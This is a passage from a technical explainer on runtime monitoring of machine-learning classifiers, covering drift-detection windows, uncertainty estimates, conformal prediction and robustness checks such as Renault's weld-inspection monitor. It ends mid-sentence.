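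To detect the changes, they trained a second network to tell new images from reference images, a method also tested in "Failing Loudly". After training on 1,000 images from each source, it had these detection rates:

| Patients or images in the new data | Batch of 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only patients with other eye diseases | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Only the lowest image quality found in the reference data | 47% | 81% | 96% | 100% |
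| Only women | 4% | 8% | 6% | 4% |

The test missed the change in patients' sex until the researchers trained the second network on 30,000 images. It then detected the change in 79% of batches of 500. The test needed only about 100 training images and a batch of 50 to detect images worse than any in the reference data.

The batch sizes in the table exclude the 1,000 new images that a clinic would have to collect for training before it could test its first batch. KS tests on the deployed model's own outputs avoid this wait, but they were less reliable for several of the shifts.

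### Choosing the window

A batch-wise monitor can wait for 500 new photographs before each test, but it will usually detect a change sooner if it uses overlapping windows, testing the latest 500 every time another 50 arrive. Suppose the alarm limit is three standard errors, to keep false alarms rare. Ignoring random variation, the mean crosses that limit once about 335 of the 500 photographs come from the faded lamp. With separate batches, the alarm would come on average about 585 photographs after the lamp faded, because the fading usually starts partway through a batch. Overlapping windows would reduce that average to about 360.

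Overlapping windows also require ten times as many tests, so false alarms accumulate. They accumulate more slowly than with independent tests because neighbouring windows share nine tenths of their photographs. This overlap also means that one unlucky group of photographs can set off several alarms in a row. An operator should count these as one alarm, not as repeated confirmation.

Engineers can run a short window to catch bursts and a long one to catch faint, lasting changes, if they account for the extra tests. DataEval also has a mode that divides the data into successive windows and flags drift in each one separately, which helps show when a gradual drift began.

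A long window is also more likely to flag trivial shifts. *Monitoring Machine Learning Models* (Heinrichs, 2023) proposes ignoring changes below a chosen size, as do Zhou and colleagues. DataEval takes a rougher approach in its test on an autoencoder's average error, treating any batch of more than 75 images as if it contained 75. The average must then rise by about 0.2 standard deviations to trigger an alarm, however large the batch. The faded lamp raises it by about that much, so the capped test would detect the fading in only about 60% of batches of 500, while the uncapped test would detect it in nearly all.

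### Computing cost

A check on each input must finish before the controller acts, and it must run on the product's own hardware. *End-to-End Trustworthy AI Engineering Lifecycle for Critical Systems* (2026), a white paper from the French defence and aerospace company Thales, lists computing power, memory, energy, size and weight among the limits that runtime safeguards must respect to avoid burdening the system's main function. A batch test can often run later or on another machine.

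Some sample-wise methods are too slow for heavy use. Bar-Shalom and colleagues left the strongest ones out of their comparison because running them on so many images would have taken too much computation. These methods read values from every layer of the network or compute gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes.

Batch tests vary even more in the memory and computation they need. The factory's monitor needs to store only the latest 500 scores to maintain their mean. KS tests on a classifier with 1,000 classes and a million reference images need a billion stored scores, or about 4 gigabytes at four bytes each. The computation for MMD grows with the square of the sample size, so Bar-Shalom and colleagues limited its reference sample to 1,000 images.

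If a monitor already scores each input, testing a batch's average score takes very little extra computation, so there is little reason not to do both. Checking only batches makes sense when nobody could act on a verdict about a single input, or when checking each input would take too long. Checking only individual inputs makes sense when inputs are so few that a useful batch would take months to collect.

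### Present, near past and near future

Kaakai and Raffi propose combining three timescales in one monitor. They illustrate the idea with a model whose output should stay between an upper and a lower bound.

**Present-time monitoring** checks whether the current output has crossed a bound. **Near-past monitoring** checks a window of recent values and is meant to catch oscillation, which a single value cannot reveal. Oscillation may be an early sign of failure even if each value is within bounds. **Near-future monitoring** extrapolates the recent trend and is meant to catch an output that is still within bounds but will cross one in the next few steps.

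A near-past rule for the factory could raise an alarm after three rejections in a row. Suppose, as before, that the sample-wise monitor rejects half of the wrong predictions and 5% of the right ones. If a fault made every prediction wrong, the rule would raise an alarm after 14 photographs on average. In normal operation the monitor rejects 5.9% of photographs, and three rejections in a row would occur by chance about once every two and a half days. That is far fewer than 98 false alarms a day, but the rule would miss an isolated error and would raise more false alarms if difficult parts tended to arrive together. The rule suits the persistent failures that most concern Kaakai and Raffi.

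For a near-future check, suppose the average brightness is 0.36, the lower limit is 0.30 and the brightness falls by 0.01 a day. If it keeps falling at that rate, the engineers have six days to replace the lamp. If the true rate could be anywhere between 0.005 and 0.015 a day, they have between 4 and 12 days. They could not use a trend to predict a sudden problem, such as a glove in front of the camera.

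Kaakai and Raffi report results only for the present-time checks, the brightness and blur limits on Renault's welds. They wrote in 2023 that near-past and near-future monitoring were still in development and that results would follow, but none seem to have appeared. The 2026 white paper from Thales, which Kaakai co-wrote, cites the 2023 paper but gives no results for either. The claim that combining all three detects more anomalies therefore rests on the design argument.

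In *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2025) used a learned component's outputs and its operating context to forecast whether the whole system would soon violate a safety requirement. They compared four deep-learning forecasters on an aviation case and a driving case, over several forecast lengths, and measured computing time and resource use as well as accuracy, since a forecast is useful only if it arrives before the violation.

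## How do uncertainty estimates feed the monitor?

An uncertainty module estimates how likely a prediction is to be wrong, or how widely the plausible answers differ. It needs no labels, so a monitor can use its output in place of the error rate. *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, 2025) builds a monitoring framework around such substitutes. A monitor can check the uncertainty of each prediction or of a whole batch, but either check works only if uncertainty rises when errors become more common.

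### What the module computes

The cheapest estimate is **softmax confidence**, which most neural classifiers produce anyway. The last layer of the network computes a raw score z_i for each class i, and the softmax function converts these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The simplest measure of uncertainty is 1 minus the highest probability. If a factory's classifier gives a part a raw score of 4 for "sound" and 0 for "faulty", the probabilities are 0.98 and 0.02, so the uncertainty is 0.02.

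**Entropy** takes all the probabilities into account. The formula is the one that the drone's monitor applied to grey values, H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i, with classes in place of grey values. For a confident prediction and a divided one, it gives:

- probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02: H = 0.98 × 0.029 + 0.02 × 5.64 = 0.14 bits
- probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45: H = 0.55 × 0.86 + 0.45 × 1.15 = 0.99 bits

With two classes, entropy is at most 1 bit and always ranks predictions by uncertainty in the same order as the highest probability does. The rankings can differ with three classes. For example, probabilities of (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) have the same maximum, but their entropies are 0.97 and 1.37 bits.

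Both measures can be very low for a meaningless input. In many networks the raw scores keep growing as an input moves away from the training data, and scores of 40 and 0 for two classes give the first a probability of almost 1. Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues (2026), in *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers*, cite this as a reason not to rely on a classifier's own confidence.

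To build an **ensemble**, engineers train several copies of the network from different random starting points, then measure uncertainty by how far the copies' predictions differ. **Dropout**, which switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step, can give a similar effect. If engineers leave it on in operation and run the same photograph through the network 20 times, the predictions vary, and their spread serves as the uncertainty estimate. This method requires training only one network, but each photograph needs 20 passes.

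**Conformal prediction** returns a set of labels instead of a number. Engineers run the trained classifier on labelled reference parts that were not in its training data. For each part, they record 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. With 999 parts and a target of 99%, they take the 990th smallest of these values. If that value is 0.70, the module returns every label with a probability of at least 0.30 for each new part. The confident prediction above gives the set {sound}, and the divided one gives {sound, faulty}, which is a reason to send the part to the inspector. The set contains the correct label at least 99% of the time, even if the classifier's probabilities are inaccurate, provided that the new parts are exchangeable with the reference parts, meaning that shuffling the two groups together would make no statistical difference.

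Generated text needs another approach, because a language model can word the same answer in many ways. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) measures disagreement in meaning. The method samples several answers to the same question, groups those that imply one another, and computes the entropy over the groups. If ten answers all give the same date in different words, the entropy is 0, even if the date is false. If they split four, three and three among three dates, it is 1.57 bits.

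### Noise and lack of knowledge

Some uncertainty, called aleatoric, comes from noise in the data and would remain however much the model learned. Khokhar and colleagues compare it to a coin toss. The rest, called epistemic, comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it.

An ensemble can separate the two approximately:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the members + disagreement between members

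Suppose the factory has an ensemble of four networks. One photograph is so blurred that all four give "sound" a probability of 0.5. Another shows a new type of bracket, and two networks give "sound" a probability of 0.99 while the other two give it 0.01. The average prediction is 0.5 in both cases, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. For the blurred photograph, each network's entropy is also 1 bit and the disagreement is zero. For the new bracket, each network's entropy is 0.08 bits, and disagreement accounts for the other 0.92.

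To handle the new brackets, engineers can label some of them and retrain the networks. Retraining can't recover a scratch that the blur has erased, and an inspector can't see it in the same photograph either, so someone has to look at the part itself.

The separation depends on the members being different from one another. Networks trained on the same photographs may share a mistake. All four would then be confidently wrong about the new bracket, and both terms would be small. A single softmax output doesn't allow the separation, because 0.5 looks the same whatever its cause.

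### Rejecting a single prediction

The simplest monitor rejects any prediction whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold. Engineers can set the threshold according to how many predictions people have time to review. If the factory's inspector can re-examine 100 of the day's 2,000 parts, they can set it so that 5% of the reference photographs exceed it. If the data drift and uncertainty rises, more than 100 parts a day will exceed the threshold, and the controller will need a rule for handling those the inspector can't re-examine.

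SPROUT, a monitor by Khokhar and colleagues, combines nine types of uncertainty measure. It treats the classifier as a black box, using only its inputs and outputs. Two measures use the classifier's own probabilities (1 minus the maximum, and the entropy). Others are based on whether different classifiers agree with it, whether it gives the same label to similar training examples, or whether an autoencoder can rebuild the input. A further model, the adjudicator, uses all these values to accept or reject the prediction.

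To build the adjudicator for tabular data, Khokhar and colleagues ran nine kinds of classifier on 26 datasets, which gave more than 13 million predictions, each marked right or wrong. They trained a random forest (a vote among decision trees) to recognise the wrong predictions from their uncertainty values alone, then tested it on five other datasets. They repeated this with five different splits of the datasets. Because the adjudicator doesn't take the original data as input, engineers can reuse it on a new task, but they still have to fit most of the uncertainty measures to that task's training data.

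SPROUT's best result was with logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on a network-intrusion dataset. The classifier was wrong on 22.63% of the records, and SPROUT rejected 22.64%, including every error. In the runway experiment's terms, the Residual Hazard fell to zero at an Availability Cost of 0.01%. For one network classifying photographs of food, SPROUT cut accepted errors from 16.7% to 3.3% of all images. It helped only a little on photographs of flowers and of facial expressions. On another intrusion dataset, it rejected about as many records as one neural network got wrong, but many errors still got through, so a good part of the rejected predictions were correct.

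Most of the useful evidence came from other classifiers. In the tabular version, measures of agreement with other models accounted for 87% of the importance that the random forest assigned to its inputs, while the classifier's own probabilities accounted for 6%. For images, the shares were 59% and 33%. These scores are rough because a random forest divides importance somewhat arbitrarily between overlapping measures.

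The near-perfect result may be due to XGBoost, one of the models SPROUT used, which Khokhar and colleagues describe as notoriously good on tabular data. A strong classifier can easily detect the errors of a weak one, but an engineer who has the strong one could deploy it instead. A harder test is whether SPROUT can find the errors of the best classifier available. SPROUT also slows classification, which took about four times as long for supervised tabular models and about five times as long for images.

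### Comparing uncertainty across a batch

A batch-wise monitor compares the uncertainty of recent predictions with that of predictions on reference data. The comparison can use any two-sample test, such as a KS test on the entropies of the predictions. Changes to features that the classifier does not use, such as a new conveyor belt colour at the edge of the picture, should have little effect on uncertainty but could easily trigger a test on the raw images.

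Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, developed a method called D3M that looks for disagreement between plausible versions of the deployed model. It has three stages:

1. **Train.** The network gets a last layer that computes a bell curve of plausible raw scores for each class, instead of one fixed score. The deployed prediction is the class with the highest average probability over these scores.
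2. **Calibrate.** The method draws a batch of m inputs from held-out data, without using their labels. For each input it samples a set of raw scores, converts them into probabilities and draws a class at random according to those probabilities. It then computes the share of the batch on which the drawn classes differ from the deployed predictions. It does this 5,000 times for the batch and keeps the largest share. Repeating the whole procedure for 1,000 batches gives a reference distribution of largest shares.
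3. **Deploy.** The monitor collects m live inputs, computes the largest share in the same way, and raises an alarm if it reaches the level that only 10% of the reference values exceed.

After the second stage, the monitor needs only the network and the 1,000 reference values. This matters to a hospital that may not keep patients' training records on the machine that runs the model.

Versions of the model that agree on familiar data but differ on new data are meant to show where the training data do not settle the answer. Sampling only the last layer produced too little disagreement, so Nguyen and colleagues added the random draw of classes, which brings ordinary noise back into the measure. A drawn class differs from the deployed prediction about as often as the prediction's uncertainty implies, and the draws for different inputs are independent. If each of 50 predictions has an uncertainty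 of 10%, the largest of 5,000 disagreement shares will typically be about 28%, rising to about 36% if the uncertainty is 15%. D3M therefore comes close to testing the batch's average uncertainty, and it will tend to miss a shift that leaves this average unchanged.

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three shifts known to reduce accuracy: heart patients from other hospitals, a new set of small colour photographs made to resemble CIFAR-10, and tissue images from another hospital. The table gives the share of shifted batches that set off an alarm. The ensemble method applies a KS test to entropies. Detectron, an earlier method, fine-tunes models during operation to disagree on the live data, and needs the training data to do so.

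| New data | D3M, batch of 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 | Ensemble, batch of 50 | Detectron, batch of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart patients | 38% | 25% | 69% | 93% | 99% | 64% | 82% |
| Colour photographs | 40% | 45% | 74% | 91% | 99% | 68% | 83% |
| Tissue images | 89% | 93% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 82% | 96% |

On the colour photographs, black-box shift detection detected the shift in only 12% of batches of 50, so uncertainty was a much better signal for this subtle shift. D3M's results varied a great deal between training runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points over ten runs for batches of 50 heart patients.

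The false alarm rate behind these figures is below 10% because Nguyen and colleagues discarded any run that reached 10%. They measured the rate on further unshifted data after each run and continued until they had ten runs below that limit. A hospital could apply the same check before release, but it could not choose the method's settings as they did, by looking for a low false alarm rate and the highest detection rate on the shifted data. It would not have data from the future shift to tune on, so detection in service would probably be worse.

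Another test of D3M used records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals to predict death within 14 days. The model's accuracy hardly changed in the years after training, so any alarm in that period was false. At a 5% significance level, D3M had a low false alarm rate, and the methods it was compared with had higher ones. A model trained on patients aged 18 to 52 lost accuracy when the new data included patients over 85, and all the methods, including D3M, detected the change.

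The paper proves limits on false alarms and missed shifts for an idealised version of D3M. In the proofs, a shift counts as deteriorating if some model that is as accurate as the deployed one on the original data disagrees with it more on the new data than on the old. This definition captures doubt about the deployed model's accuracy, which may not have fallen. The proofs also show that the method can fail if the deployed model is poor. The alternatives may then disagree with it so much on familiar data that new data add no further disagreement, and the detection rate is little better than the false alarm rate.

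### Turning distance into uncertainty

The methods so far take uncertainty from the model's predictions. SafeML, a family of monitors, takes it from the distance between live data and training data. Its earlier versions only classified that distance as acceptable or not. *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate* (Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues, 2023) converts the distance into a number from 0 to 1, which is meant to be the expected error rate. "Scope compliance" means that the component is working in the conditions for which it was designed. A graded value lets the controller adapt to the situation, for example by tolerating less uncertainty from a pedestrian detector near a school.

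Farhad and colleagues trained a network on German traffic signs and added fog, frost or both to half of the test images. They grouped images into batches of 50, with the share of wrong predictions rising in steps from none to all across batches. They used features from the network's last layer to measure each batch's distance from the training data, then fitted a curve that gives the error rate as a function of distance. In operation, the monitor measures the distance of a new batch and reads the uncertainty off the curve. The uncertainty is 0 for distances below the calibration range and 1 for distances above it.

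They tested the estimate on new batches and rejected those with an uncertainty above 0.5. With the Cramér–von Mises distance, the monitor caught six of the eight batches in which most predictions were wrong, and also rejected three acceptable ones. When they replaced the fog with snow, it again caught six of eight but rejected six acceptable batches. With two kinds of blur, neither of which it had met in calibration, it caught all eight and rejected seven acceptable ones. (The KS version seems to do better in the first test, with no false rejections, but its published counts imply 12 bad batches where the counts for most other distances imply eight or nine, so there may be a mistake.)

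The growing number of false rejections reflects the method's main assumption, that changes that move the features equally far always do equal harm. The curve records how much harm fog and frost do to this network. If another kind of change moves the features just as far but does less harm, the monitor will overestimate the uncertainty, and if it does more harm, the monitor will underestimate it.

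### When confidence stops matching accuracy

A classifier is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 90% of the labels that the factory's classifier assigns with 90% confidence should be correct. Engineers can check this on labelled reference data and rescale the probabilities if necessary. But the correction is only reliable for data like the reference data, and a monitor is meant for cases where the data differ.

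Label shift can break calibration even when the model isn't faulty. Pneumonia is more common in January than in August, but the pneumonia predictor would still give a coughing patient the low probability that was right in August, with the same low uncertainty. Concept drift can be worse. If the factory's customer tightens the limit on scratches, the error rate rises while every measure of uncertainty computed from the photographs stays the same.

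Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, constructed an extreme case by fitting a simple classifier to artificial data and adding a large weight to a copy of it, on a feature that was always zero in the reference data. The two classifiers made identical predictions on the reference data, so their accuracy, calibration and conformal sets were also identical. Once the feature became nonzero, the original was right 82% of the time and the copy 41%. The extra weight was large enough to turn an evenly divided prediction into one with 99.97% confidence, so an uncertainty monitor on the copy could have reported less uncertainty as its errors increased.

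A more realistic test used two classifiers for Reddit posts, one based on the text and the other on data about the author and the forum. The text input was corrupted, and the two classifiers' probabilities were averaged. The combination was wrong on 45% of posts, while the better classifier alone would have been wrong on 29%. The text classifier evidently stayed confident despite the corruption. If it had become properly unsure, its probabilities would have been close to 0.5 and would have had little influence on the average.

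With two classifiers and two classes, weighting each classifier by its confidence can never change the decision, because the more confident classifier already determines the plain average and extra weight only increases its margin. Shakhovska and colleagues treat the fact that this weighting gave exactly the same error rate as a plain average as further proof that confidence misleads, but the result was guaranteed and doesn't support that conclusion.

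Drift can also make conformal sets unreliable, because it breaks the exchangeability on which their guarantee depends. The module continues to return sets with a nominal coverage of 90% or 99%, but the share that contain the right answer can be much lower, and measuring that share requires the correct labels.

### A small rise in uncertainty and a large rise in error

Shakhovska and colleagues followed two classifiers, without retraining them, as their training data aged. One used a message's text to predict whether it would be among the most or the least forwarded in eleven Telegram channels that report on war. It was trained on 4,000 messages posted in January 2026. The other predicted whether Reddit posts about the climate would get many or few upvotes, and was trained on 4,000 posts from 2019.

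The paper describes a monitor that combines three signals, but the published series contains only one, the average of 1 minus the highest probability. The last column gives the share of conformal sets that contained the correct label, against a target of 90%. These shares come from separate runs with the same amount of training data.

| Data | Period | Mean uncertainty | True error rate | Sets with the correct label |
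|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telegram | January | 0.212 | 13.4% | 95.3% |
| | February | 0.232 | 24.0% | 89.1% |
| | March | 0.247 | 27.5% | 86.6% |
| | April | 0.242 | 30.9% | 83.2% |
| | May | 0.242 | 34.6% | 81.0% |
| Reddit | 2019 | 0.241 | 15.3% | 95.5% |
| | 2020 | 0.255 | 28.6% | 87.3% |
| | 2021 | 0.263 | 31.8% | 86.1% |
| | 2022 | 0.268 | 33.9% | 85.9% |
| | 2023 | 0.268 | 34.5% | 84.0% |

For a calibrated classifier, this measure of uncertainty would equal the error rate. On Telegram, the measure rose by 3 percentage points, from 21.2% to 24.2%, while the error rate rose by 21 points. On Reddit, it rose by less than 3 points, while the error rate rose by 19. In both cases, uncertainty rose by about a seventh as much as the error rate, and the classifiers went from underconfident to overconfident.

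Shakhovska and colleagues measure the agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 0.60 for Telegram and 0.90 for Reddit. This method replaces each value with its rank and measures how well the two orders match, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match. It ignores the size of the changes. If uncertainty had risen slightly every year, from 0.2410 to 0.2414 over five years, its correlation with the steadily rising Reddit errors would have been 1.

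There are also only five periods, so a random order would match the error rates at least as well as the Telegram series does about 18% of the time, and at least as well as the Reddit series does about 4% of the time. The paper's claim that the monitor "anticipates" errors up to six years ahead is too strong, because each value comes from the same period as the error rate it is compared with, and the Reddit series ends four years after the training year.

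The starting error rates may be too low. On fresh data from the training period, about 90% of the conformal sets should contain the correct label, whatever the size of the training set. In January the share was 90.6% with 300 training messages but 95.3% with 4,000, and the Reddit results follow the same pattern. This may be because some test messages were also in the training set, which would lower the January error rate and exaggerate the jump to February. The later months don't have this problem, yet from March to May mean uncertainty fell slightly while the error rate rose by another seven points.

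This is probably because the classifier's confidence depends on whether a message contains familiar strings of letters that strongly favor one label. When readers lose interest in a subject but the words for it stay the same, the classifier adds up the same weights, gets the same high score and is wrong more often. On Telegram, the share of messages on which it was confident and wrong rose from 1.7% in January to 10.3% in May.

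Uncertainty was more useful for deciding which messages to refuse. On the drifted Telegram data, the error rate was 29.2% with no refusals and 22.8% on the remaining messages when the monitor refused the most uncertain 30%. Of every 30 messages it refused, the model would have got about 13 wrong and 17 right. Refusing 30 at random would have caught about nine errors. The paper's headline figure, a 28% cut in errors, matches the Reddit result when the monitor refuses half of all posts.

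A batch test on mean uncertainty would probably have detected the change between January and February. If the individual values were spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, the mean of 500 messages would have a standard error of about 0.0065, and the rise of 0.020 would be three times that. The difference between March and May is less than one standard error, so the operator could not have learned from the same test that things were still getting worse. Methods that estimate accuracy from confidence start from the same probabilities and have to correct for this.

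## How do robustness measurements feed the monitor?

A robustness module measures how much an input can change before the prediction, or the component's accuracy, changes. Engineers can take these measurements before release, using labeled images that they have deliberately degraded, and use the results to set fixed limits for the monitor. The module can also run in operation, where it tests how easily each new prediction changes and doesn't need labels.

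### From a robustness curve to a limit

*Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), a report by Airbus Protect, LNE and Numalis for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), describes the usual robustness test. Engineers add noise to images in steps and plot performance against the noise level. Where performance is too low, an expert looks at the noisy images and decides whether they are still realistic for the intended use.

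The same curve can set a monitor's threshold. Suppose the engineers in the invented factory darken a set of labelled reference photographs in steps and get these error rates:

| Average brightness | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 2% | 2.2% | 3% | 9% | 25% |

If an error rate of 3% is tolerable, the lower limit for brightness is 0.30. The monitor then only has to measure the brightness of each new photograph, which takes almost no computation.

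The curve is an average over many photographs. At a brightness of 0.27, the monitor rejects every photograph even though the classifier gets 91% of them right. The curve also describes only one kind of degradation at a time, so a photograph that is slightly dark and slightly blurred may pass both limits and still cause an error. Testing combinations soon takes a lot of work, since ten levels each of brightness, blur, rotation and position make 10,000 combinations.

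### The weld-inspection monitor at Renault

Renault's weld classifier had this kind of monitor. According to IRT SystemX's *Confiance.ai reveals its tool-based methods*, Renault already knew that automatic inspection was feasible, but its quality managers were reluctant to use the system at stations where an operator checked the welds, especially critical ones. The carmaker took the problem to Confiance.ai, a French research programme on trustworthy AI.

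Kaakai and Raffi worked with Renault's staff to pick brightness and blur as the two image properties that most affected the classifier's performance. They then plotted the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, on images altered to a range of brightness levels. The score stayed high over a middle range, so they used the edges of that range as the monitor's brightness limits. They set a limit for blur in the same way.

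In LNE's evaluation on 11,000 images, an alarm counted as correct if the image had medium or heavy degradation, and as false if it had slight degradation or none. The results differed by type of degradation:

| Degradation | Degraded images that set off an alarm (recall) | Alarms that fell on degraded images (precision) |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical motion blur | 90% | 68% |
| Horizontal motion blur | 96% | 68% |
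| Too dark | 99% | 79% |
| Too bright | 100% | 75% |

Kaakai and Raffi want fewer false alarms, but they stress recall because missing a defective weld is much worse than a false alarm. However, LNE's recall counts degraded images, not misread welds. Neither check can catch the classifier misreading a weld in a sharp, well-lit image.

The precision also depends on how many of the test images were degraded, which the paper doesn't report. If half were, the figures imply that between 26% and 45% of the acceptable images set off an alarm. On a production line where 1% of images were degraded, the same monitor's alarms would be correct only 2% to 4% of the time. The real figure might be better, because slightly degraded images are the hardest to judge, and a test set probably contains more of them than a production line does.

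A later version of the case comes closer to measuring what a carmaker needs. The 2025 *Industrial and Trustworthy AI Challenge* was a public competition to build a weld classifier that could answer "OK", "KO" (defective) or "unknown". Its *ML-Trustworthy Evaluation Protocol* assigns a cost of 3,000 to passing a defective weld, but only 20 to sending a sound weld to the operator as "unknown" and 41 to sending a defective one. A monitor therefore loses points for sending the wrong images to the operator, even if it detects blur well.

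The protocol measures robustness separately, as the area under the performance curve for blur, brightness, rotation and position. This is useful for comparing classifiers but not for setting a monitor's limits. Suppose one classifier has an F1 score of 0.80 at all ten levels of blur, and another scores 0.98 at the first eight levels and 0.08 at the last two. Both average 0.80. A blur limit after the eighth level would raise the second classifier's average to 0.98 but leave the first's at 0.80.

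The organisers' documents also disagree about the limits. The European Trustworthy AI Foundation's *Renault Welding inspection* allows rotations of up to 10° and shifts of up to 100 pixels, but the protocol tests rotations of up to 30° and shifts of only 20 pixels. The foundation gives no numerical limit for blur, and the protocol adds blur until a person can no longer see the weld. A classifier may fail well before that point, so Kaakai and Raffi's method of finding the limit from the classifier's performance is better for a monitor.

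### Perturbing each live input

Fixed limits treat all photographs of the same brightness alike. To find out whether a particular prediction is fragile, the module can make several slightly altered copies of the input, run the component on each, and count how many copies get the same label as the original:

stability = copies with the same label / all copies

If 14 of 20 copies of a photograph keep the label "sound", the stability is 0.70. Calculating it doesn't require knowing whether the part is actually sound.

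The alterations must not change the correct answer. Slight noise, blur or changes in brightness are usually safe. Software testers call this a metamorphic test, because it relies on a known relation between the answers to two inputs instead of the correct answer to either. In other metamorphic tests, the answer should change in a predictable way. *Can artificial intelligence models be trusted?*, from the French research institute CEA-List, describes a tool called AIMOS, which the institute used to test 45 neural networks for avoiding collisions between drones. When the angle of an approaching drone was mirrored, the network was supposed to mirror its manoeuvre. Forty-two networks were more than 95% stable by this measure, and the other three were between 60% and 70% stable. CEA-List also used AIMOS before deployment to rank Renault's weld models by their stability on increasingly blurry images.

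EASA says engineers sometimes use such transformations in monitoring, to detect when a component is near "a zone of instability in its decisions", but warns that the result depends partly on chance because the module can test only a limited number of copies. If 5% of all possible noisy copies would change the label, 20 random copies still have a 36% chance of all keeping it. Twenty copies are enough to find very fragile predictions, however. A monitor that rejects any prediction for which fewer than 18 of the 20 copies keep the label will reject about 96% of predictions with a true stability of 0.70, but only about one in a thousand of those with a true stability of 0.99.

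### Distance to the decision boundary

A classifier divides the input space into regions, one or more for each label. The decision boundary is where the label changes, and an input's distance from it is the size of the smallest change that would alter the prediction.

For a linear classifier with two classes, which decides by the sign of w·x + b, there is an exact formula:

distance = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖

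With w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (2, 1), the score is 6 + 4 − 5 = 5 and the length of w is 5, so the distance from x to the boundary is 5/5 = 1. A neural network has a curved boundary, but engineers can estimate the distance by dividing the gap between the two highest raw scores by the length of the gap's gradient, which measures how fast the gap changes as the input changes.

A measure that leaves out the gradient takes less computation. *Results of the Robustness Evaluation*, from a testing tool by the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, defines prediction stability as the difference in confidence between the top two classes. This can be misleading. Suppose two photographs both get raw scores of 4 for "sound" and 0 for "faulty", and therefore the same confidence of 98%. If the gap between the scores changes at a rate of 10 per unit of distance for one photograph and 100 for the other,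 the estimated distances to the decision boundary are 0.4 and 0.04, so the second prediction is ten times as fragile.

Neither estimate guarantees the lower limit on the distance that a safety argument needs. A search that finds a label-changing alteration of size 0.4 proves that the true distance is at most 0.4, but the search may have missed a smaller one.

### A certified radius

A certified radius is such a lower limit. No change smaller than the radius can alter the prediction, whatever its direction. **Randomized smoothing** can compute one for large networks without analysing their internal structure:

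1. Add random, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every value in the input.
2. Run the classifier on the noisy copy and record the label.
3. Repeat many times, and return the most common label as the prediction.

Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The certified radius is

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

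Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies. For σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two values are 1.28 and −1.28, so

R = 0.125 × 2.56 = 0.32

The formula comes from the case of a flat boundary. If 90% of noisy copies stay on the input's side of the boundary, the input is 1.28 standard deviations away from it. With a noise standard deviation of 0.25, that distance is 1.28 × 0.25 = 0.32. A flat boundary is provably the worst case, so the smoothed prediction is at least this robust for a boundary of any shape.

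The probabilities come from a limited number of runs, so engineers have to use a cautious estimate. If 90% of the copies agree and the engineers want 99.9% confidence, they can certify a radius of about 0.19 with 100 runs, 0.28 with 1,000 runs and 0.31 with 10,000 runs. If one run takes 5 milliseconds, 1,000 runs take 5 seconds one after another. The factory photographs a part every 14 seconds in an eight-hour day, so it has time for 1,000 runs but not 10,000. Even 1,000 runs would usually take too long for a car or an aircraft.

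The certificate applies only to the majority vote, so the factory would have to use the vote as its prediction instead of the original classifier's single answer. It would probably also have to train the classifier on noisy images, because many networks perform badly on noise that was not in their training data.

The radius measures the total change to an image as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. For a small colour photograph with 3,072 values, a radius of 0.32 allows every value to change by about 1.5 of the 255 brightness steps. For a full-HD colour image, like most of Renault's, it allows about a thirtieth of one step. A lamp that fades even slightly changes the image far more. The certificate covers only small changes, including carefully aimed ones, so the monitor still needs brightness and blur limits to deal with large, ordinary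 changes.

### Comparing new decisions with old ones

The component's own history can reveal instability without any extra model runs. Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, present a tool called Clemont that stores every input and output. When a new decision arrives, Clemont raises an alarm if an earlier input was nearly the same but led to a different output. In symbols, it searches for an earlier pair (x′, z′) such that

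distance(x, x′) ≤ ε and distance(z, z′) > δ

where x and z are the new input and output, and engineers choose ε and δ. It also lists the conflicting decisions so that a person can examine them. Because it treats the model as a black box, its speed doesn't depend on the model's size.

The difficulty is searching a history that keeps growing. Clemont offers several ways to do it:

- **Brute force** compares the new input with every stored one. The time grows in proportion to both the number of stored inputs and the number of values in each.
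- **A k-d tree** repeatedly divides the space of inputs in two, so that a search can skip regions that are too far away. It works best when each input has few values.
- **Sorting-based search** gives each input a key. If two keys differ by more than ε, the inputs are also more than ε apart, so only inputs with similar keys need a full comparison.
- **Binary decision diagrams**, a compact way of storing yes-or-no functions that engineers also use to verify computer chips, record which cells of a grid contain earlier inputs. If the new input's cell and its neighbours are empty, there is no conflict. Otherwise Clemont checks the inputs in those cells by brute force.

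The tree and the sorted list need rebuilding as inputs arrive. Clemont therefore searches recent inputs by brute force and periodically adds them to the main index. If a rebuild takes 2 seconds and each brute-force comparison takes a microsecond, the best interval is about 2,000 inputs, which adds an average of about 2 milliseconds per input. When ε limits the difference in each value separately, Clemont can also split the values among several processors, because two inputs are close only if they are close in every part.

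Gupta and colleagues ran Clemont on sequences of photographs that included deliberately altered ones. The average search times per image were:

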